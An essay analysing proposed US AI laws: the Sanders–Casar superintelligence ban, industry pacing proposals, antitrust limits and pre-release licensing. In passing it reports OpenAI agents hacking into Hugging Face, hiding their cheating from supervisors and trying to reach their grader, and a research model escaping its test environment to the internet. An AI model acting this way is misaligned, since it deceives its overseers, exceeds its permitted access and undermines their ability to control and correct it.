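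The bill also bans weaker systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, beginning with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

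Schlangen reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with just one such trait, even for internal use. This clause would probably have more effect than the ban in the bill's title, because it could apply to models that exist today.

### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the ceiling in the treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted. DeepSeek-R1 would fall below this threshold. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would reach it in about 23 days. The pause would therefore restrict the large developers but not most universities and small companies, at least at first. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could in two years match a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, using about a ninth of the computation, and the pause would not apply.

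The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill gives no end date, so whoever controls hiring at the department would control the length of the pause. Congress could prolong it by withholding money, and a president who disliked AI could do so by leaving senior posts empty. A president who wanted the pause over could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules. Donald Trump would probably try to end it quickly, since he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

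Once the rules were in place, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would also monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would work with the State Department towards an international ban.

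These parts fit together badly. A model large enough to need a charter will very likely have at least one precursor trait, and the bill bans models with precursor traits outright. The department would have little to approve unless developers could remove the trait first. The sponsors seem to intend this, but nobody knows how to make a model that is fluent in human language and reliably unable to deceive. The official section-by-section summary is also milder than the ban Schlangen describes. Stan reports that the summary treats self-modification as a warning sign.

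People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face dissolution, which Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### Would current models break the law?

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw the models that frontier companies already have, citing the sponsors' September press release. In it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits. Schlangen grants that people could argue about what counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

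The text supports this reading less firmly than the press release does. Automating "the process" of AI research could mean doing all of it without people, from the first idea to the finished model. Claude, Anthropic's model, does a great deal of the company's research work, but Anthropic still employs researchers to direct and check it. If automating any single step were enough, the clause would also cover an ordinary script that tests training settings. A judge would hesitate to impose a 20-year sentence for that, because American courts tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Judges also give little weight to press releases. The case against Claude is stronger if it relies on the words "greatly accelerate", and there is now some evidence about how large the acceleration is.

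That evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

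METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends considerably on the method of analysis. Handling the benchmarks differently gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

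METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the explanation, but it thinks other factors also influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If the 80 percent guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate on the main estimate, but to only about 1.3 times on the estimate that includes other developers.

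Most of the evidence concerns well-defined tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) warns in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the findings may not carry over to messier work. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important part of the argument.

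Anthropic's safety policy offers a standard for "greatly". It defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, where AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed it. A company that calls its speed-up dramatic would have trouble convincing a jury that it is not great. But a prosecutor relying on METR's report would struggle to prove the point beyond reasonable doubt, because the report's range runs from 1.1 to 2.9.

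The hacking trait is much easier to establish. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. The incident appears to show two precursor traits. The bill covers internal use, so it would not matter that OpenAI was only testing the agents.

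Neither Claude nor those agents clearly count as superintelligence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, which is hard to reconcile with an ability to disempower humanity. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. So Schlangen's conclusion is probably right, although the word "automate" is not the best support for it. Under the wording he quotes, some of the leading models of 2026 would be illegal to possess, which would be a bigger problem for the companies than a pause on new development.

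### The objections

The most serious libertarian complaint is that the Act is vague. Many ordinary improvements "could lead to" superintelligence, including longer memory, better planning and cheaper training. If only the six listed traits count, companies have some guidance, but even those traits are broad. A poker program that bluffs, for example, deceives humans. The Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what is illegal, which is what Hayek meant by rules that people can plan around. Congress could fix part of the problem by naming specific tests and pass marks, but developers would then train their models to pass them, and the tests would soon be out of date.

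Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. This objection isn't decisive on its own, because the law already punishes people for possessing nerve gas or plutonium before anyone is hurt, and even Thierer accepts precaution for uranium. But a chemist can identify plutonium with certainty, and few people need it, while a model that can help design a chemical weapon can also help a drug company. The precursor clause makes no allowance for a model's honest uses, although Mill allowed for the honest uses of poison.

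The sponsors' opponents outside the libertarian camp put more weight on those uses. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology-policy think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" that could deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and lower prices. ITIF does support some oversight. In an earlier statement against banning superintelligence, it recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems (ITIF, 2025). Those measures may be adequate for errors that society can survive and correct, but they offer much less protection against the kind of error the sponsors have in mind.

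Another complaint is that a conviction would not require intent. Schlangen reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is reckless who consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, so an engineer could commit a crime by starting a training run that turned out badly. A prosecutor could call any large training run reckless because every frontier developer knows that new models sometimes have unexpected abilities. If an executive had warned the public about the danger, as Amodei has, those warnings would be evidence against him.

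The recklessness standard has some merit, however. If only intentional violations were criminal, a company could protect itself by not testing its models for dangerous abilities. Punishing recklessness removes that incentive, because refusing to test is a way of ignoring a risk. A better draft might keep the standard but protect developers who tested carefully, reported what they found and stopped.

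Schlangen scorns the idea that saving humanity requires a new cabinet department. Limited-government writers object more specifically that one official, whom the president could replace, would decide which companies may build the most important technology of the time. Stigler would expect the largest AI companies to court that official and to welcome a charter system that kept smaller rivals out. The pause would also last until the department was ready, so delays inside the department would extend its power over the industry. Using an existing agency would avoid some of the expense and the wait, but officials would still decide which companies may enter the industry.

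Conservatives have tended to object for other reasons. *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall, favoured regulation and security over a ban. Trump sees AI as a race with China and said in the week of the bill's introduction that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". That view is nearly the opposite of the libertarian complaint, because a government that regards superintelligence as a national prize could end up directing the industry as closely as Sanders's department would.

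Some people who want stronger safeguards also withheld support. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between the American and Chinese leaders. The two positions are consistent, because a person can think superintelligence is extremely dangerous and still doubt that a ban in one country would prevent it without an international agreement.

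### How the supporters answer

Sen. Bernie Sanders relies mainly on the companies' own admissions. He told reporters that if their leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more powerful. He compares the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic. In a press release from Sanders's office, Casar says advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Casar also rejects voluntary commitments that each company bases on its own tolerance for risk, saying no other industry works this way.

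These arguments work well against people who want no rules at all, but they defend the bill's wording less well. A city makes food trucks meet standards that owners can look up and inspectors can measure, such as refrigerator temperature. It does not make it a crime to own a kitchen that could poison someone.

Casar responds to the charge that the bill gives up the benefits of AI by saying that it would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The computation threshold supports his claim by exempting smaller models, though the precursor clause would still make a small model illegal if it can hack into computers. The sponsors respond to concerns about China by saying that the bill would make an international ban official American policy, with export controls as one of the tools. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the tech industry,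 oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

Fortune reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on the result. Speaking only for himself, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz said that the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe". Both were backing restrictions on their own employers, so it is hard to accuse them of trying to shut out competitors. However, the endorsers are a self-selected group, and their statements concern the danger of superintelligence, so someone could agree with them and still want to delete the precursor clause.

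### Banning recursive self-improvement alone

On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In a podcast interview released five days later, he said a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority for the next Congress and might even win Republican support. He said the ban would last until people had better control of the situation. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already announced plans for a similar bill. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and add criminal penalties, as Stan reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

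The case for acting on recursive self-improvement specifically has become stronger. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. If the estimates are roughly right, the more dangerous systems would arrive through recursive self-improvement, and a law that slowed it would delay them without affecting most uses of AI.

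A skinny bill could also avoid several objections to the larger one. It would not need a new cabinet department, although some agency would have to enforce it. If it regulated developers' conduct rather than their models' capabilities, hospitals and programmers could keep the models they have. That would answer much of ITIF's complaint about lost benefits, although the benefits of future models would still be delayed.

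It would not fix the vagueness, which would become the main problem. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The closest it comes to a definition is the same phrase about automating or greatly accelerating research. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement, and the answer isn't obvious. AI's role can range from suggesting a line of code that a programmer accepts to a group of agents designing, training and testing the next model while people read the results. Frontier developers work somewhere in between, and where they fall changes from month to month.

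Congress could limit the speed-up itself, such as to 1.5 times the old rate. METR's work suggests that this would fail as a criminal rule. With eleven weeks of unusual access, its researchers estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times using one reasonable analysis and 1.4 times using another, so the same company would be guilty or innocent depending on the method. A regulator would also need constant access of this kind to the information that Anthropic insisted on redacting.

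A rule about conduct would be easier to obey. Congress could forbid an AI system from starting a large training run, or from changing the code that trains a frontier model, unless a named employee had approved the step. Companies could understand in advance what the rule required, and inspectors could check the records. Punishing a person who knowingly ignored the rule would also raise fewer doubts than punishing someone for an ability a model turned out to have. But an employee could approve hundreds of steps a day without understanding them, and the research would go on almost as fast as before. To slow it substantially, Congress would have to restrict the everyday help engineers get from AI. That would require close supervision of private research, which the skinny bill's possible Republican supporters would be least likely to accept.

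## AI companies' proposals to slow down together

The companies that build frontier models have begun to call for slower AI development, on gentler terms than Sanders and Casar propose. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, eleven days before the two introduced their bill. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly backed it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. An agreement among their four companies could slow AI without a new government department, but it could also break the law.

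### What Amodei proposes

Amodei proposes three steps, not necessarily to be taken in order. First, each frontier company would give embedded outside evaluators about the same access as an employee, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, mainly China's, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic adopted the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. The other two steps depend on the first, because a company is unlikely to slow down if it has only a competitor's promise to do the same.

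Amodei insists that this is not a pause. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. That year's models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

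In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this could be done safely.

The difference from a pause is smaller than this suggests, because a company that may not proceed until its safeguards are adequate must pause whenever they are inadequate. Carlsmith's checkpoints would work in much the same way. Anthropic itself had asked in June for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. Amodei seems to object mainly to starting with a halt and making developers earn the right to resume. Under his plan, they would keep going unless a check revealed a problem, so much depends on who runs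 the checks and what happens after a bad result.

The November essay outlines federal legislation to enact the plan, with five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is the most novel. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of it internally. Unlike Casar's proposed ban, the speed limit would let AI help build its successor under human supervision.

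Both ideas need a way to measure how far the process has gone, and METR's uncertain estimate showed how hard that is. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. By the first measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Those figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They are interesting as a company's account of itself, but a law could hardly rely on a company's own models to judge its compliance.

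### OpenAI's capability limits

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that limit would be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

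It does suggest a yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen before. If a model gives a probability of 1/2 to the word that actually comes next in a sentence, and 1/8 to the word after that, the probabilities multiply to 1/16, the same as if it had given each word 1/4. Its perplexity is 4, because it did as well as someone guessing among four equally likely words each time. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Real tests use fragments of words and far more text, and researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

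OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and that the later stages mostly harness that intelligence. He also published OpenAI's own scores, although this helped competitors. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests its models on its internal source code. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns are conversions of these losses, on the usual assumption that they use natural logarithms.

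| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

A limit on perplexity would apply to the result of training, so unlike the computation limits in the MIRI treaty and the Sanders bill, it would not go out of date as training became more efficient. A METR employee makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies can also plan for a published limit.

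However, a chatbot from 2022 and a model that solves open problems in mathematics differ by less than a quarter of a point on this scale, so a limit would have to be accurate to about the second decimal place. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides words into fragments, and OpenAI admits that it held back only a small amount of text for the test. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Regulators could therefore set a limit of 0.70 without knowing which abilities it would rule out.

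Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it would work badly as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. It is also easy to game. A company near the limit would want a worse score, and could probably get one by removing material that resembled the test from its training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports an example from Kaplan. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have the same loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, a gap that opened entirely after pretraining.

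The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz points out that the company's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If governments had set a limit in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss, it would have stopped the unusually large GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly everything else OpenAI released until late 2025, including its first reasoning models.

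Kaplan also warns that capping pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This fear is reasonable because rewarding high scores can teach a model to cheat, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to reach the system that graded them. But Kaplan himself says Pachocki wants limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two companies are closer than they appear in the exchange. They disagree about what to measure, and Kaplan says he is eager to work on it together.

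### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI has already paused some of its work twice on its own. On 18 August 2026, while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). In a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had escaped its test environment and gained limited access to the internet.

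OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what changed afterwards. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually look for holes in the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which use evidence to argue in writing that a system is safe enough for its next use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

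These repairs are useful, and they show that a leading company can stop training for safety reasons without ruining itself. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it hasn't said how large. But the pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI still released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It used the time to fix its containment, which is a much smaller job than learning to make models that do not try to escape. A halt long enough for that research would put a company at a much greater disadvantage, and both companies say they need their competitors to slow down with them.

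### Why an agreement may be illegal

An AI company may slow its own development for any reason, but an agreement among competitors to slow down together may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts are particularly hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce, which for AI companies includes better models. Executives convicted under the Act can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

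In a close precedent, the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers in 1969 for allegedly conspiring to hold back competition in pollution-control equipment, and they settled. Good motives may not be a defense. In 1978 a professional society argued before the Supreme Court that it had forbidden engineers to compete on price because cheap engineering endangers the public. The court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was unsafe, and said that such arguments belonged in Congress. AI companies that agreed to delay better models because the race was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

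Companies can usually share safety research, report incidents to one another and develop common tests, provided they remain free to compete. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion, or whether slowing the release of new capabilities would need special protection. The answer probably depends on the kind of agreement, since a shared test for hacking ability looks like an ordinary industry standard, but an agreement not to release better models before a set date looks like a cartel.

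OpenAI's limits fall somewhere between the two. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as limits that each laboratory would adopt on its own, and separate decisions are not an agreement. But if each company announced that it would hold back as long as the others did, a judge might see little difference between those announcements and an agreement.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within about a week of Amodei's first essay, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs say the slowdown made their paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit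 claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs have at least two difficulties. Several executives praising the same essay does not prove they made a deal, and American courts require more than parallel behaviour. The alleged slowdown is also hard to find, because METR's October assessment suggests that Anthropic was speeding up. Still, the case gives any company's lawyers a reason to advise against the next joint statement.

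Government permission could take several forms, some of which would give the companies little protection. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue over a particular plan, but consumers and state governments could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption that protects the companies from all such suits. It could also require the slowdown by law, so the companies would not need to agree on anything. Fortune notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, which the Constitution protects in any case.

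If there must be a slowdown, people who favour limited government have reason to prefer one imposed by statute. A statute applies to everyone, and voters can remove the legislators who passed it. An antitrust exemption would let a few companies decide in private how fast a technology develops, which Hayek would have called monopoly.

### The cartel objection

A joint slowdown would have most of what a successful cartel needs. The members could spend less on racing one another while their customers went on paying. Embedded evaluators would catch members who cheated. A law requiring every frontier company to join would remove the remaining threat of an outsider who ignored the agreement and sold something better. This is very close to Stigler's account of why industries want regulation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, written for the Washington Monthly from the anti-monopoly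 side, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", though they favour structured talks on safety.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf argues that Anthropic is the most likely winner. He observes that the company was already winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters, was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf believes that Amodei's worry is sincere but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The sale raised about $81 billion in November, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026).

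Who gains would depend on the design. A ceiling on capability is hardest on the leader, which reaches it first and has to wait while the others catch up. If the rule limits how fast each company may improve, the leader can stay ahead. Anthropic proposed a speed limit when it was ahead, and OpenAI proposed a ceiling when it was behind. Both may have good technical reasons, but each chose the design that would probably disadvantage it less. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

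Neither design would hurt small companies much at first, because their models are well below the frontier. These companies would suffer later, when they neared the frontier and had to pay for evaluators, audits and risk assessments that an established company had already paid for. Developers outside the agreement, including Chinese ones, would gain the most from a slowdown that the government did not enforce. Members of the agreement therefore have a strong reason to want enforcement, whether their motive is safety or profit.

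Karpf's deeper complaint is that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. He writes in his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but Karpf answers that bank supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He would rather the Federal Trade Commission enforced the law more aggressively. This is a fair criticism of what Anthropic has volunteered so far, but it overstates the case against the whole plan, because the September essay already asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory and the November essay is mostly about legislation. Libertarians will find Karpf an awkward ally, because he thinks the companies have too much power and would give more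 of it to the state.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", is less interested in whether Amodei is honest. He agrees that developers are proceeding without adequate care, but he thinks "sincere worry is thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with elitism. He argues that people have mixed motives and tell themselves a story that makes those motives look coherent. He also rejects the idea that safety means getting the technology into the right hands, because anyone can become grandiose and self-protective when competing for limited resources. Goertzel has his own stake in the debate, having long promoted decentralised AI as an alternative to the big laboratories. His argument is still useful because it makes Amodei's sincerity less important. If competitive pressure weakens good intentions, the rules have to work for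 a company whose leaders mean well and later change their minds.

### The companies' reply and the White House's resistance

Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. He adds that the strategy encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best current practices are inadequate.

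The details of the November essay are stronger evidence in Anthropic's favour. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and says complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A firm that only wanted to protect itself would normally ask for a single national rule and immunity for anyone who followed it. These positions are hard to explain as simple protectionism, though they don't show that his rules would be cheap for small competitors to follow.

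OpenAI argues in an essay that a cautious company will fall behind unless everyone follows the same rules. Some of its employees agree, though they don't have the same incentives as its executives. Constantin counts a July appeal by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other laboratories among the forerunners of the November proposal. But OpenAI's essay also says that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power", which is the best argument against letting competitors coordinate.

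The Trump administration has taken the critics' side. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, and Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company. Trump also wants to win the race to superintelligence, which gives the administration a reason to object that is unrelated to competition policy. The administration does not reject all cooperation on safety, and the companies signed a White House accord on standards in September. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. They could pass an exemption or a version of Amodei's five principles, but Trump could veto either.

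## Government approval before an AI model is released

Licensing would let the government decide when each AI model is ready for release, a decision that companies would keep if they only agreed among themselves to slow down. In May 2023, Sam Altman urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Two years later, he told senators that requiring approval before a release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI.

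In June 2026, OpenAI proposed something in between. Its framework, reviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not stop a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would have little force unless CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

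President Trump's executive order of 2 June expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). It gave the government 30 days of access to certain models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wider shift since 2023, with the federal government now more worried about overregulation.

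### The Senate draft of September 2026

By September, senators were discussing a stronger power than either OpenAI or Trump had proposed. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that their draft bill would let the government block the release of an advanced model it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also give developers a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would override some state laws.

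*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the bill in mid-September, when its text was still unpublished, so the only criterion reported for blocking a model is that it be "unsafe". *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products, but Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. Negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have, and the reports do not name the official who would order a block.

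On this description, the draft creates a veto rather than a licence, because a company may release a model unless an official says no. A licence would keep the model off the market until an official said yes. A slow or understaffed agency would delay fewer models under a veto, but it would also let through more of the dangerous ones. The difference might shrink in practice, because a company would be unwise to release a model while the secretary's questions were unanswered.

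The right to go to court protects companies, but how much depends on details that the reports leave open. If a block stayed in force during the case, a company could win after a year and find its model obsolete. A power to block releases also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported her concerns among other disagreements on 11 September, though the bill was still the most likely route to action that year. By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026)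 quotes Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

Trump had already suggested that he would not sign such a bill because he considered existing powers adequate. Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on an AI bill of their own, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

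### How a licence would work

No American law requires a licence for an AI model, but earlier bills and other licensed industries show what the process would involve. Congress would first have to say which models need permission. It could set a threshold for computation, which a company can check for itself. A July 2026 Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) instead covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. This definition is tied more closely to the danger, but a company might not know whether its model qualified until someone had tested it.

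A developer above the threshold would then submit an application describing the model, its intended users and its security, along with its own test results. The application could look much like the safety cases OpenAI already writes for its internal reviews. Next, officials or an approved laboratory would test the model with and without its safeguards, trying to make it hack a network or explain how to grow a pathogen. The agency could approve the model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as release only to customers whose identity the company had checked.

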